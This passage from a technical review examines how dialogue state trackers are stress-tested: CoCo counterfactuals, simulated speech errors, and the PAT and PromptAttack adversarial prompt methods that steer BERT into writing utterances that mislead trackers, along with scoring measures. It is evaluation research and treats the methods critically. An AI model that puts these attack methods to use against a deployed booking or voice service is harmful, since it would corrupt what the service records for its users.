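$$B' = (B \setminus L) \ \text{updated with} \ L'.$$

When no candidate for a turn passes the filters, a variant called CoCo+ keeps the user's original sentence and replaces only the values. Both CoCo and CoCo+ can combine slots that often occur together in MultiWOZ, slots that rarely do, or any slots that make sense together.

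### How much accuracy the trackers lost

The hardest version was CoCo+ with rare slot combinations and values from outside MultiWOZ. TRADE's joint goal accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6%, and TripPy's from 61.3% to 35.5%.

TRADE's overall score understates the drop in its accuracy, because CoCo doesn't change turns where the user adds nothing to the state, such as a goodbye. Correct answers on those turns contributed 13.8 points to the score both before and after the change. Correct answers on all other turns contributed 35.6 points before the change and 4.8 after it.

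New values alone account for much of the loss. When Li and colleagues kept the original sentences and only replaced values with ones absent from the training data, accuracy fell by up to 11.8 points. Values from outside MultiWOZ altogether cost each of the three trackers about 10 points more. Li and colleagues also ran CoCo with one part missing at a time:

| Version of CoCo | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
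|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 26.2% | 31.6% | 42.3% |
| Never drops a slot | 25.7% | 31.1% | 42.1% |
| Never adds a slot | 30.4% | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| Never changes a value | 34.1% | 40.9% | 48.3% |
| No check for extra slots | 25.3% | 30.5% | 41.3% |

Changed values lowered the scores of TRADE and SimpleTOD more than added slots did. The reverse was true for TripPy, perhaps because a tracker that copies values has less trouble with an unfamiliar name. Removing the check for extra slots lowered scores by only about a point, so the large losses don't depend on that filter.

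Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Matters*, looked into why new values are so damaging. They replaced different shares of the slot values throughout each conversation with others from MultiWOZ's list of possible values. TRADE's joint goal accuracy fell from 49.1% to 45.9% with a tenth of the values replaced, to 26.0% with half, and to 15.5% with all of them. MERET, a similar tracker with a pretrained language model, fell from 50.9% to 16.3%.

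Part of the explanation is that slot values in MultiWOZ are unevenly distributed. Cambridge was the departure station in 46.8% of cases in the original test set but 3.7% after full replacement. The F1 score for Cambridge fell from 0.956 to 0.321, although it was the most familiar value. The trackers may have kept predicting Cambridge when the user had named another station.

Huang and colleagues also traced the failure to the part of TRADE that writes a slot's value, whose accuracy fell from 89.5% to 56.8%. The accuracy of the slot gate, which decides whether a slot needs a value, fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%. TRADE's weight $p^{\text{gen}}$ also rose in the train domain, so the model relied more on its vocabulary and less on the words of the conversation. When values are unfamiliar, it should instead copy what the user said.

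### Why CoCo is not a label-preserving attack

CoCo is a directional test, because it replaces the correct belief state $B$ with $B'$, whereas an adversarial utterance leaves $B$ unchanged. CoCo samples a new goal, writes a request for it and keeps the result whether or not any tracker would fail on it.

TRADE's 30.8-point fall therefore measures how badly it handles requests unlike those in its training data. It is not an attack success rate, and comparing it with one would be misleading. To reduce the fall, a developer would first look for names and slot combinations missing from the training set, rather than for phrasings that cause errors.

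The same generator can make label-preserving paraphrases if it receives the original goal unchanged. Li and colleagues used it this way for their human ratings. The usual version, which changes both the goal and the wording, is best run before a service expands, such as when a booking company is about to add a new city. Because both change at once, the test can't show whether the tracker would misread a familiar request in unfamiliar words.

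### Speech errors aimed at slot values

In LAUG's speech recognition test, whether an error falls on a slot value is random. Speak & Spell, which Lee and colleagues built to produce training data, places errors deliberately. It needs no voice synthesis because a language model writes the errors as text in two steps.

The first step introduces errors anywhere in the sentence. Lee and colleagues ran the speech recognizer Whisper on 300 hours of public recordings and paired each correct transcript with Whisper's version. For a new utterance, their program converts the text into phonetic symbols and finds the three correct transcripts that sound most like it. With these three pairs as examples, the language model writes a misheard version of the new utterance.

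In the second step, the program tags the slot values and prompts the language model to replace only the tagged words with something that sounds similar. In the train request, it would tag "Leicester", "Cambridge" and "13:45". Lee and colleagues give examples such as "bailey's crossroads" becoming "baley's crossroads" and "cheap" becoming "sheep".

The two steps together changed 95% of named entities, compared with 69% for the first step alone and 39% for voice synthesis followed by recognition. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, the number of sounds changed per error had nearly the same distribution as in Whisper's real errors, but the match was much worse with Llama 2.

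A tester who uses this method gets many errors where they do the most harm. The score does not measure how often customers would encounter those errors, because the language model is instructed to produce a high error rate. Synthesizing speech and transcribing it with the recognizer that the service uses gives a better estimate of the frequency.

A tracker also cannot undo some of the errors. In one example "indian restaurants" becomes "indonesian restaurants", and in another "marion" becomes "maryland". The label in the first example is right because the user asked for Indian food, but a tracker that reads only the transcript would reasonably record Indonesian. Such cases are fair tests of a complete voice system, which could ask the user to confirm, but they should not count as tracker errors.

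Misheard values remain a problem even with better speech recognizers. Before special training, Lee and colleagues' tracker had a joint goal accuracy of 45.2% on 50 conversations with hand-corrected text. On the full test set, it reached 34.9% with transcripts from a large version of Whisper and 29.9% with a small one. *Spoken Function Calling* (2026) found that misrecognized proper nouns and numbers are the main bottleneck when language models turn transcribed speech into software commands.

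### Other generators from 2025

Prompted language models can now do much of what LAUG does with separate programs. In *Leveraging LLMs for Written to Spoken Style Data Transformation*, Gulzar, Busto and colleagues (2025) prompt language models to rewrite written conversations in a spoken style and to supply the labels. They made the conversations for training, but the same approach could be used to test a tracker before a text-based service adds a voice option.

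*Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) adds a second person to the conversation. The method first uses speech act theory, which classifies utterances by what they do, such as asking or promising, to pick a type of interjection. A language model then writes the interjection and checks it. After the train request, for instance, a companion might say, "Will that leave us time for lunch?" Rewording a single user's sentence can't show whether a tracker confuses two speakers, so this generator suits testing trackers on devices that a family shares.

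*Interpretable and Robust Dialogue State Tracking via Natural Language Summarization with LLMs* (2025) simulates noise by replacing 10% or 20% of the words in each utterance with random tokens. Three of the eleven words in the train request are slot values, so replacing two words at random would destroy at least one value about half the time (27 cases in 55). Nobody could then recover the full request from that sentence. SC-EDA avoids this by skipping the values, so it is the better choice for measuring a tracker's tolerance of noise.

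Some recent trackers don't read a transcript. *Approaching Dialogue State Tracking via Aligning Speech Encoders and LLMs* (2025) connects a speech encoder directly to a language model, and its best version reached a joint goal accuracy of 42.2% on SpokenWOZ, a set of spoken conversations. *The Speech-LLM Takes It All* (2025) still describes spoken tracking as significantly behind written tracking. Misspellings like "lester" are useless for testing a tracker that takes audio as input. A tester could write paraphrases, disfluencies or new requests as text and convert them to audio with a voice synthesizer, but synthetic speech would lack much of what made the 240 real recordings difficult.

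## Generating utterances with adversarial prompts

LAUG, CoCo and back-translation rewrite conversations without targeting a particular tracker's weaknesses, whereas PromptAttack tries to make the tracker err. It blanks out some of the user's words, puts a misleading prompt in front of the utterance, and has a masked language model fill the blanks. It then removes the prompt and gives the changed utterance to the tracker.

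### Filling in blanks

A masked language model such as BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling a blank, based on the words on both sides. In "Can you give me the ____ of the adc theatre please?", likely candidates include "address" and "name". The mask-and-fill technique uses these probabilities to replace words without a list of synonyms. Its results tend to read naturally because BERT gives higher probabilities to words that suit the sentence.

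A replacement word can fit the sentence but change the user's request. For example, "cheap" and "expensive" fit equally well before "restaurant", so the generator must not change slot values. Mask-and-fill also doesn't favor words that mislead the tracker, since BERT's top prediction may be the original word or a harmless alternative. A prompt can steer BERT toward misleading words because its predictions depend on the whole input, including text that the attacker adds and later removes.

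### "It is a bad movie"

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement*, used this idea to fool text classifiers. Their method, PAT, attacks a positive film review in four steps:

1. Blank out 15% of the words at random.
2. Put "It is a bad movie" in front of the review. (For a negative review, the added sentence is "It is a good movie".)
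3. Let BERT fill the blanks, but block antonyms of the original words with the help of WordNet, a dictionary of word relations.
4. Remove the added sentence and submit the review to the classifier.

The added sentence should make BERT more likely to choose words that go with bad films. In one case, "You watch for that sense of openness, the little surprises" became "You watch for that sense of openness, of little surprises". The classifier's label switched from positive to negative, although hardly any reader would change their judgment. Other results were worse English, as when "A man is riding a motorcycle" became "A young, riding a motorcycle".

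Yang and colleagues compared PAT with TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack that Morris and colleagues examined, on 200 examples from each of three datasets. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, here GPT-2, so lower figures suggest more fluent text. These are the results against classifiers built on BERT:

| Dataset | TextFooler, success rate | TextFooler, perplexity | PAT, success rate | PAT, perplexity |
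|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 48.4% | 600 | 43.0% | 396 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 82.6% | 192 | 30.3% | 94 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 69.9% | 1,023 | 66.3% | 456 |

PAT's text was more fluent than TextFooler's on all three datasets but fooled the classifier less often, even though Yang and colleagues allowed TextFooler only five substitutes per word. With its original list of 50, TextFooler's success rate is above 90%. The restriction was reasonable because a longer list contains more false synonyms, but the table doesn't show how PAT compares with the original TextFooler.

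PAT's perplexity on sentence pairs is also uncertain. The journal version of the work, *A prompt-based approach to adversarial example generation and robustness enhancement* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), gives 128 instead of 456. It lists the old figure, 456.09, for a different attack, SemPSO, so one of the two versions probably contains a copying error. The journal version also adds BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT but queries the victim model repeatedly. On short reviews, BERT-Attack succeeded 49.0% of the time with a perplexity of 464, so PAT was again somewhat more fluent and somewhat less successful.

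PAT can generate candidates without querying the victim, which is attractive when queries are limited. But the attacker would still have to submit the candidates to find out which ones worked. Yang and colleagues made 50 masked versions of each example and probably counted the example as a success if any version fooled the classifier. If so, their 43% success rate is for an attacker with 50 tries. If the tries were independent, a chance of only 1.1% per version would be enough to produce that rate.

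The wording of the added sentence made some difference. On short reviews, the success rate was 43.0% with the sentences about a good and bad movie, 35.7% with "I like the movie so much" and "I hate the movie so much", and 34.6% with "I think it is funny" and "I think it is boring". The gap between the best and worst wording is about 15 reviews, not far beyond what chance could produce. The 2022 paper has no run without an added sentence, so it doesn't show how much of the success comes from random replacement alone.

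Yang and colleagues argue that PAT exploits weaknesses that a classifier inherits from its pretrained language model, but their results suggest that the attack can work without those inherited weaknesses. PAT uses BERT to fill in its sentences, yet a BiLSTM, an older type of network that does not contain BERT, misclassified 42.0% of PAT's short reviews, almost the same share as the BERT classifier.

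Two extensions of PAT raise questions about adapting it to trackers. In the first, Yang and colleagues gave BERT further training on fewer than 500 known adversarial examples. This raised the success rate on short reviews to 55.3% but also raised perplexity to 590. The examples came from TextFooler, which repeatedly queries the model it attacks, so this version depends on earlier queries. In the second, GPT-2 adds a sentence to the text and PAT then alters the result. An extra sentence does little harm in a film review, but in a booking it could easily introduce a new slot value.

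### From two labels to thirty slots

A film review has only two possible labels, so an attacker can write the opposite sentence by hand. A tracker for MultiWOZ has 30 slots, and some of them can take a great many values. Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid writing a separate prompt for each, so the discrete version of PromptAttack builds one from the tracker's own answer:

1. Run the tracker on the utterance and take a slot that it fills.
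2. Pick a different value for that slot at random. The values come from the dictionary that CoCo uses.
3. Insert the slot and the wrong value into the template "belief states: [s] = [v];".
4. Blank out some of the user's words, avoiding slot values, slot-related words and stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of".
5. Put the prompt before the utterance and let BERT fill the blanks.
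6. Remove the prompt and give the new utterance to the tracker.

For "I am looking for cheap food", the prompt might be "belief states: restaurant-price range = expensive". This is meant to steer BERT toward words associated with an expensive restaurant, while the user's "cheap" stays in place. The attack succeeds if the tracker records any wrong belief state, even if it isn't "expensive".

Dong and colleagues print the versions of one request that several methods produced. The table reconstructs how the discrete variant would have handled that request. The original request, the final request and the tracker's two answers come from their paper. The wrong value, nusha, is invented for illustration, and the position of the blank is inferred from the word that changed.

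| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original request | "Can you give me the address of the adc theatre please?" |
| Tracker's answer | attraction name = adc theatre |
| Random wrong value | nusha |
| Finished prompt | "belief states: attraction-name = nusha;" |
| Masked request | "Can you give me the ____ of the adc theatre please?" |
| BERT's input | The prompt, followed by the masked request |
| BERT's choice | name |
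| Request without the prompt | "Can you give me the name of the adc theatre please?" |
| Tracker's new answer | attraction name = adc theatre |

The attack failed because the tracker still found the theatre. BERT may have produced "name" because the word is in the prompt, as part of "attraction-name". If so, the wrong value did not affect the result. With a continuous prompt, BERT instead generated "Can you give me the support of the adc theatre please?", and the tracker recorded no attraction. "Support" is an odd word here, but the sentence still names the theatre.

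### Which words may change

Most requests offer little to change. After setting aside values, slot-related words and stopwords, Dong and colleagues found at most four changeable tokens in 59.3% of utterances and fewer than ten in 95.5%. A token is a word or a piece of one. If $l_t$ is the number of changeable tokens and $r$ the share that the tester wants to change, PromptAttack replaces

$$\max(1, \; r \, l_t)$$

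tokens. Dong and colleagues set $r$ to 10%, 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, which changed between 1.0 and 4.4 tokens per utterance on average, or 7.7% to 28.1% of the average utterance.

The main attack results use the highest setting, where BERT replaces every word the rules allow, even though the perturbation ratio is only 28.1%. The choice of which words to replace is then no longer random, and BERT has to rebuild the sentence from the values, the slot-related words, the stopwords and the prompt. The adc theatre example changes only one word, so it is milder than the attacks behind these results.

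In the train request used earlier, "I'm leaving from Leicester and should arrive in Cambridge by 13:45", three words are values, "leaving" and "arrive" relate to slots, and most of the rest are stopwords. If the program recognized all of these, the rules would leave it almost nothing to change.

The program missed some slot-related words. In one published failure, "a train that leaves leicester" became "a train that is leicester", and TripPy recorded Leicester as both departure and destination. In another, "a three star place" became "a three some place", and TripPy recorded no star rating. The word "leaves" marks Leicester as the departure point, so it is as much a part of the request as the name. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest protecting such words better in future work.

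The rules also protect only the old values, so BERT can still write new ones. PAT at least blocks antonyms, but Dong and colleagues describe no such filter for PromptAttack. The discrete prompt may make the problem more likely, since it puts a rival value in BERT's input that BERT could copy into a blank. A tester can reduce the risk by rejecting any filled word that matches an entry in the slot-value dictionary, as long as the dictionary includes close variants.

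Which belief state the program uses to protect the values also matters. Dong and colleagues say that the discrete prompt relies only on the tracker's predictions and has no access to the correct entries in the test set. If the masking step uses the same predictions, any value the tracker missed is unprotected, and BERT may erase it. If the step uses the correct belief state instead, the attacker needs labeled conversations. Developers have those, but an outsider attacking a live service would have to label conversations by hand.

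Dong and colleagues' formula for filling a blank has the same weakness as a sentence read out of context. It gives the probability of a word $w$ as

$$P(w \mid p_{\text{att}}; u^m),$$

where $p_{\text{att}}$ is the prompt and $u^m$ the masked utterance. Earlier turns do not appear in it. A filled word can therefore suit the sentence but not the conversation, for instance by asking for the name of a theatre that the system has just named.

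### Prompts made of numbers

The discrete variant queries the tracker for each new utterance. To avoid this, Dong and colleagues also tried continuous prompts, where a single prompt is used for all utterances. BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, before processing it. A continuous prompt is a short sequence of such vectors, and the attacker can set their numbers freely because they don't have to match any real word.

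The tuning puts these vectors in front of the utterances in MultiWOZ's training set and runs TripPy on them. TripPy's own parameters stay fixed, and only the numbers in the prompt change. The first objective is to make TripPy as wrong as possible:

$$\underset{p_{\text{att}}}{\arg\max} \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}} \left[ L\big(B, f(p_{\text{att}}; e_u)\big) \right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

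- $p_{\text{att}}$ is the prompt, made up of the vectors $p_1$ to $p_m$;
- $u$ is a user utterance from the training set $\mathcal{U}$, and $e_u$ is the same utterance as vectors;
- $f$ is TripPy, which receives the prompt followed by the utterance;
- $B$ is the correct belief state;
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as TripPy's answer moves away from $B$;
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the utterances, and $\arg\max$ selects the prompt that makes this average largest.

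The second objective has a definite wrong answer as its target. It replaces every value in $B$ with "none", which gives an emptied belief state $B'$, and looks for the prompt that brings TripPy closest to it:

$$\underset{p_{\text{att}}}{\arg\min} \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{U}} \left[ L\big(B', f(p_{\text{att}}; e_u)\big) \right]$$

For "I am looking for cheap food", the first objective rewards any move away from "cheap", such as recording "expensive", while the second rewards only a failure to record a price.

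TripPy's loss shows how this works inside the tracker. As Heck and colleagues define it, the loss combines three parts:

$$L = 0.8\,L_{\text{gate}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{span}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{refer}}$$

The first part measures errors by the slot gates, which decide whether a slot gets a value and where that value comes from. The second measures errors in locating a value in the user's words, and the third measures errors in choosing another slot to copy from. All three use cross-entropy, which for a single decision is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target answer.

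Suppose the price gate gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Its cross-entropy is then 0.11. If the first objective pushes the probability down to 0.01, the figure rises to 4.6. Under the second objective the target is "none". Raising the probability of "none" from 0.05 to 0.95 lowers the cross-entropy from 3.0 to 0.05. (These probabilities are made up for illustration.)

The two objectives also treat empty slots differently. If the user gives only a price in the first turn, 29 of the 30 slots should stay empty. The emptied state $B'$ matches the correct one on all 29, so the second objective does not reward changing them. The first objective rewards errors on these slots as well, including values the user never mentioned.

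The effect of a "none" output depends on the conversation, because TripPy keeps a slot's old value until it finds a new one. If a user names a price for the first time, the record would have no price, but if the user switches from cheap to expensive, the record would still have "cheap".

### Choosing and shortening the prompt

Dong and colleagues tuned each prompt for ten passes over the training data with the Adam optimizer. They saved the prompt after every pass and chose the one that gave the lowest joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ's validation set. They do not say whether they ran this check with the prompt still in front of the utterances, or after BERT had filled the blanks and the program had removed the prompt. Only the second would measure the attack as they use it.

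They also tried prompts of 5, 10 and 15 vectors with the loss-maximizing objective:

| Vectors in the prompt | Numbers to tune | TripPy's joint goal accuracy, 7.7% of tokens changed | TripPy's joint goal accuracy, 28.1% changed | Attack success rate, 28.1% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 59.0% | 53.3% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 7,680 | 59.2% | 53.5% | 15.9% |
| 15 | 11,520 | 59.3% | 54.1% | 15.1% |

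The shortest prompt did slightly more damage, perhaps because ten passes were enough to tune 3,840 numbers but not three times as many. The differences are small. In joint goal accuracy, 0.8 points is about 59 of the 7,368 turns in the full test set, and Dong and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show how much the result varies by chance.

The number of changed words mattered far more than the length of the prompt. With five prompt vectors, raising the perturbation ratio from lowest to highest lowered joint goal accuracy by 5.7 points and increased the attack success rate from 4.6% to 16.3%. A tester with limited time would learn more by trying several ratios than by trying several prompt lengths.

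### Does PromptAttack need the tracker's parameters?

Dong and colleagues state that PromptAttack needs only the tracker's output and no model parameters, whether the prompts are discrete or continuous. This is true of the discrete variant, for which an attacker needs the predicted slots for each utterance, a dictionary of possible values and an ordinary copy of BERT.

The description of the continuous variants doesn't support the claim. Calculating cross-entropy requires the probability that TripPy gives to each possible answer, not just the predicted slots. The prompt also enters TripPy as vectors, whereas a deployed tracker accepts text. An attacker would have to bypass the step that turns words into vectors, which normally requires a copy of the model.

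Adjusting the prompt seems to require gradients. Dong and colleagues introduce continuous prompts as vectors tuned by back-propagation, which calculates gradients backward through the network, and they name Adam as their optimizer. The gradient for a prompt vector depends on TripPy's parameters, so tuning the prompt requires those parameters even if they never change.

An attacker could in principle estimate the gradients from outside by changing one number in the prompt at a time and measuring the change in loss. For a prompt of five vectors, a single step would take 3,840 extra runs on each batch of utterances. The attacker would still need a way to feed vectors to the tracker and read its probabilities. Dong and colleagues don't describe such a method, but they name a public code repository where anyone who wants to use the continuous variants can check how the program updates the prompt.

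As described, then, the variants differ in access as follows:

| | Discrete prompt | Continuous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Tuning on labeled training data through TripPy's loss |
| TripPy queries for each new utterance | At least one | None, if labels supply the values to protect |
| Access to TripPy | Predicted slots only | Gradients, so white-box |
| Access to the other three trackers | None | None |

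The continuous variants use TripPy as a surrogate, so they are black-box attacks only against the other trackers. One of those trackers, which Dong and colleagues call CoCo, is TripPy trained with extra data from the CoCo generator. Success against it is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than success against SimpleTOD or TRADE, whose designs differ from TripPy's.

The continuous variants use TripPy's gradients when attacking it, so a fair baseline would use them too, for example to find the words whose replacement raises the loss most. Someone who can see only the outputs of a supplier's tracker can run only the discrete variant on it directly.

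### How could TripPy's vectors steer BERT?

The continuous prompts have a second problem. Dong and colleagues tune them on TripPy but then place them in front of a masked utterance for BERT to fill in. The tracker never receives the prompt during the attack, and a prompt that confuses TripPy directly would not necessarily make BERT choose words that confuse TripPy.

A prompt vector close to TripPy's vector for "expensive" might also influence which words BERT chooses, because the two models are related. TripPy encodes conversations with BERT-base-uncased, the same version of BERT that Dong and colleagues use to fill the blanks. TripPy's copy was trained further on dialogue state tracking, but both copies started from the same parameters and use vectors of the same size. If the further training left TripPy's word vectors near their original positions, the prompt vector would also be close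 to BERT's vector for "expensive", and BERT might then fill the blanks with words that suit an expensive restaurant.

But neither objective includes a masked word, so the tuning does not directly reward BERT for choosing damaging words. Most of TripPy's loss comes from the slot gates, which use one vector for the whole turn, whereas BERT predicts a masked word from the vector at that word's position. The tuned vectors may also be far from those of any real word, and BERT's response to them could then be largely arbitrary. BERT could still produce unusual words and cause errors, but not for the reason on which the method is based.

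A tester can check the tuned prompt without running a tracker by comparing BERT's probabilities for each blank with the tuned prompt, with no prompt and with random vectors of similar size. If the tuned prompt changes the probabilities no more than random vectors do, the tuning has probably had little effect. If its changes are consistent and differ from those of random vectors, the tester can examine which words become more likely and whether those words cause errors.

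### What the BERT-M baseline can show

Dong and colleagues included BERT-M, a method that uses no prompt. It blanks out random words, excluding stopwords and words related to slot values, and BERT predicts the 20 most likely words for each blank. BERT-M fills the blank with the least likely of these 20. In the adc theatre request, it changed "give" to "email", and the tracker still recorded the right attraction.

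At the same perturbation ratio, BERT-M fooled TripPy about a third as often as PromptAttack did. The prompt may not be the only reason, because the two methods probably also choose words differently. BERT-M deliberately uses BERT's 20th most likely word. PromptAttack seems to use the most likely one, since Dong and colleagues give no special selection rule for it and describe its filled words as consistent with the context.

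This could favor either method. The twentieth choice should usually be stranger, and strange words might cause more tracker errors. It is also less likely to be the original word, which matters because an unchanged utterance cannot cause a new error. PromptAttack changed 94% to 96% of utterances, depending on the variant. But an unusual word may have little effect if TripPy still recognizes the words around the value. The methods differ in both the prompt and the selection rule, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

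The content of the prompt may not matter much on TripPy. Attack success rates were between 16% and 18% whether the prompt was a random wrong value in words, vectors that maximize the loss, or vectors meant to produce an empty state. On SimpleTOD, however, the loss-maximizing prompt did far more damage than the other two, so the content may matter for some trackers.

Dong and colleagues report no test with a random prompt, nor one that removes the prompt and leaves everything else the same. Such a test would be cheap to run. The tester would blank out the same words in every condition, use the same copy of BERT, always take its likeliest word, and change only what comes before the utterance:

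| Condition | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| No prompt | The damage from mask-and-fill alone |
| The template with the correct value | The effect of the template's wording |
| The template with a wrong value | The added effect of the wrong value |
| Random vectors | The effect of any unfamiliar input |
| Tuned vectors | The added effect of tuning |

The correct-value condition is most useful for the discrete variant. If "belief states: restaurant-price range = cheap" caused as many errors as the same prompt with "expensive", the errors would not depend on the value being wrong. A developer could then generate the same kind of test without querying the tracker for its predicted slot.

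## Scoring the damage and comparing trackers

A tester runs the tracker on the original and altered test sets and checks the belief state at every turn. The tracker can get the whole state right on both versions of a turn, on neither, on only the original, or on only the altered one. The common measures of damage combine these four outcomes differently, so the same attack can look mild on one measure and severe on another.

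### Three measures from the same turns

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the tracker gets the full belief state right at turn $i$ of the original test set, and 0 otherwise. Let $b_i$ be the same for the altered version. For $n$ turns, the measures are

$$\text{fall in joint goal accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\sum_i a_i (1 - b_i)}{\sum_i a_i}$$

$$\text{consistent joint goal accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i b_i$$

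The fall is the score before the attack minus the score after it. The attack success rate, as defined here, is the share of turns the tracker got right before the attack that it gets wrong afterward. Consistent joint goal accuracy, which Cho and colleagues introduced for trackers, is the share of all turns that the tracker gets right both before and after the attack.

PromptAttack's best result on TripPy shows how the measures fit together. With the continuous prompt that aims for an empty belief state, joint goal accuracy fell from 61.3% to 52.0%, and the attack success rate was 18.2%. If that rate covers only the turns TripPy first got right, the attack spoiled 18.2% of 61.3%, or 11.2 points. Accuracy fell by only 9.3 points, so TripPy must also have gained about 1.9 points on turns it had first got wrong:

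| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 50.1% | 11.2% | 61.3% |
| Wrong before | 1.9% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| Total | 52.0% | 48.0% | 100% |

Consistent joint goal accuracy is then about 50.1%. On the full test set of 7,368 turns, the attack would have turned about 820 correct predictions into errors and accidentally corrected about 140 wrong ones.

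This calculation depends on the denominator, which Dong and colleagues don't state. They define the attack success rate as the proportion of adversarial examples that "successfully mislead model predictions". The rate can't be the share of all turns that went from right to wrong, because they report one rate of 60.0% for SimpleTOD, which got only 56.0% of turns right before the attack. It also can't be the share of all turns that are wrong after the attack, which would be 48.0% for TripPy.

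The rate may instead cover every turn where the prediction changed, including changes from one wrong state to another. TripPy's consistent joint goal accuracy would then be between 47.5% and 52.0%. The scoring script in the paper's public code should show which definition was used. The calculations below assume that the rate covers only initially correct turns.

### What each measure leaves out

The fall in accuracy is losses minus gains, so an attack that spoils many correct predictions can still look harmless. LAUG's paraphrases lowered TRADE's joint goal accuracy by only 0.6 points, but their attack success rate was 14.1%, meaning they spoiled about one in seven of the turns TRADE had handled correctly. TRADE lost about 7.0 points on those turns and gained about 6.4 on turns it had originally got wrong.

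The attack success rate doesn't account for those gains or for the tracker's original accuracy. A tracker that gets 10% of turns right, and still gets 90% of those right under attack, has an attack success rate of 10%. That looks better than TripPy's 18.2%, even though the tracker gets 90% of turns wrong before any attack.

Consistent joint goal accuracy has the opposite problem, since it mixes accuracy with stability. A score of 50% could come from a tracker that got half the turns right and still got them right after the change, or from a perfect tracker that got half of them wrong afterward. The score can't exceed the lower of the accuracies before and after the change, but it can be much lower than both. In an example from Cho and colleagues, a tracker that scores 60% both times could have a consistent joint goal accuracy of 60%, if it gets the same turns right each time, or as low as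 20%.

Readers can fill in the whole two-by-two table if a study reports joint goal accuracy before the attack, joint goal accuracy after it, and consistent joint goal accuracy. But the table doesn't show which slots failed. When Li and colleagues broke down TripPy's results on their hardest CoCo test by slot, accuracy had dropped for every slot, especially most train slots and the day of a hotel booking. Those errors would matter much less to a company that sells only restaurant bookings than to a rail company.

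### PromptAttack's results on four trackers

Dong and colleagues trained four trackers on MultiWOZ 2.1 and scored them all with the clean-up rules from CoCo's code. Each cell below gives joint goal accuracy after the attack and, in brackets, the attack success rate. The PromptAttack rows use the highest perturbation ratio, 28.1% of tokens.

| Method | TripPy | TripPy with CoCo data | SimpleTOD | TRADE |
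|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test set) | 61.3% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| LAUG word edits, values unchanged | 60.5% (1.9%) | 61.9% (1.6%) | 53.6% (9.5%) | 48.8% (4.9%) |
| LAUG paraphrases | 60.3% (5.6%) | 61.5% (4.7%) | 52.6% (19.3%) | 48.8% (14.1%) |
| LAUG disfluency | 56.5% (9.3%) | 56.1% (11.4%) | 38.8% (36.6%) | 31.7% (39.9%) |
| BERT-M | 58.9% (5.0%) | 60.1% (4.8%) | 49.6% (16.4%) | 45.9% (11.5%) |
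| PromptAttack, discrete | 53.6% (16.0%) | 53.7% (16.9%) | 38.9% (37.9%) | 35.8% (34.0%) |
| PromptAttack, loss-maximizing | 53.3% (16.3%) | 54.1% (16.3%) | 25.0% (60.0%) | 35.7% (34.1%) |
| PromptAttack, empty state | 52.0% (18.2%) | 52.8% (18.4%) | 37.4% (40.6%) | 35.8% (33.3%) |

All three versions of PromptAttack beat word edits, paraphrases and BERT-M on every tracker, usually by a wide margin. This is the best-supported result in the table. The discrete version needs only TripPy's predicted slots and did nearly as well as the continuous versions except on SimpleTOD. A tester who can't see inside a tracker therefore loses little by using it.

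Disfluency reduced TRADE's accuracy to 31.7%, four points below PromptAttack's best result, so the broader claim in the paper's introduction, that PromptAttack reduces accuracy the most on every tracker, is wrong. On SimpleTOD, disfluency did about as much damage as two of PromptAttack's three versions. LAUG's repairs have an advantage because they include a rival value, which PromptAttack is meant to avoid, but disfluency may be the more useful test for a developer of a voice system.

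### One result that stands out

The loss-maximizing prompt caused the largest fall in the paper, lowering SimpleTOD's score by 31.0 points, from 56.0% to 25.0%. The empty-state prompt lowered it by 18.6 points and the discrete prompt by 17.1. On the other three trackers, the two continuous prompts gave results within 1.3 points of each other.

The 12.4-point gap on SimpleTOD is about 910 turns, far too many to be explained by the choice of test conversations. But Dong and colleagues report only one result for each kind of prompt, and a second tuning run with the same objective could produce quite different vectors. The prompt may have led BERT to write an odd word or punctuation mark that causes errors in SimpleTOD. Because SimpleTOD writes its whole belief state as text, it could lose several slots at once. TripPy and TRADE handle slots separately, so they might be less affected. Someone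 with the saved predictions could test this by counting how many of SimpleTOD's new errors are empty states, wrong values or badly formed lines.

Until somebody repeats the run, a fall of 17 to 19 points is the safer estimate for SimpleTOD. Quoting the best of three versions for each tracker also makes the method look more effective than it is, because an attacker without access to the victim wouldn't know in advance which version to use.

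### How far the attack transfers

Dong and colleagues prepared their utterances on TripPy, so the other three columns show whether the attack transfers. One of them, TripPy with CoCo data, scored within 0.8 points of ordinary TripPy after PromptAttack. The experiment therefore covers three tracker designs, and the evidence for transfer between designs comes from SimpleTOD and TRADE.

PromptAttack fooled SimpleTOD and TRADE about twice as often as it fooled TripPy, mainly because those two trackers are easier to fool. Every other method in the table also did more damage to them than to TripPy. BERT-M, which makes no use of TripPy, had attack success rates of 5.0% on TripPy, 16.4% on SimpleTOD and 11.5% on TRADE. PromptAttack's empty-state prompt had 3.6 times BERT-M's success rate on TripPy, 2.5 times on SimpleTOD and 2.9 times on TRADE, so it kept most of its advantage when transferred to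 the other two trackers.

The averages also don't show whether the same utterances fool different trackers. To test this directly, one could split the altered utterances into those that fooled TripPy and those that didn't, then compare how often each group fools SimpleTOD. If the two rates were equal, using TripPy as a surrogate would not help an attacker choose utterances for SimpleTOD.

### CheckDST's comparison of tracker designs

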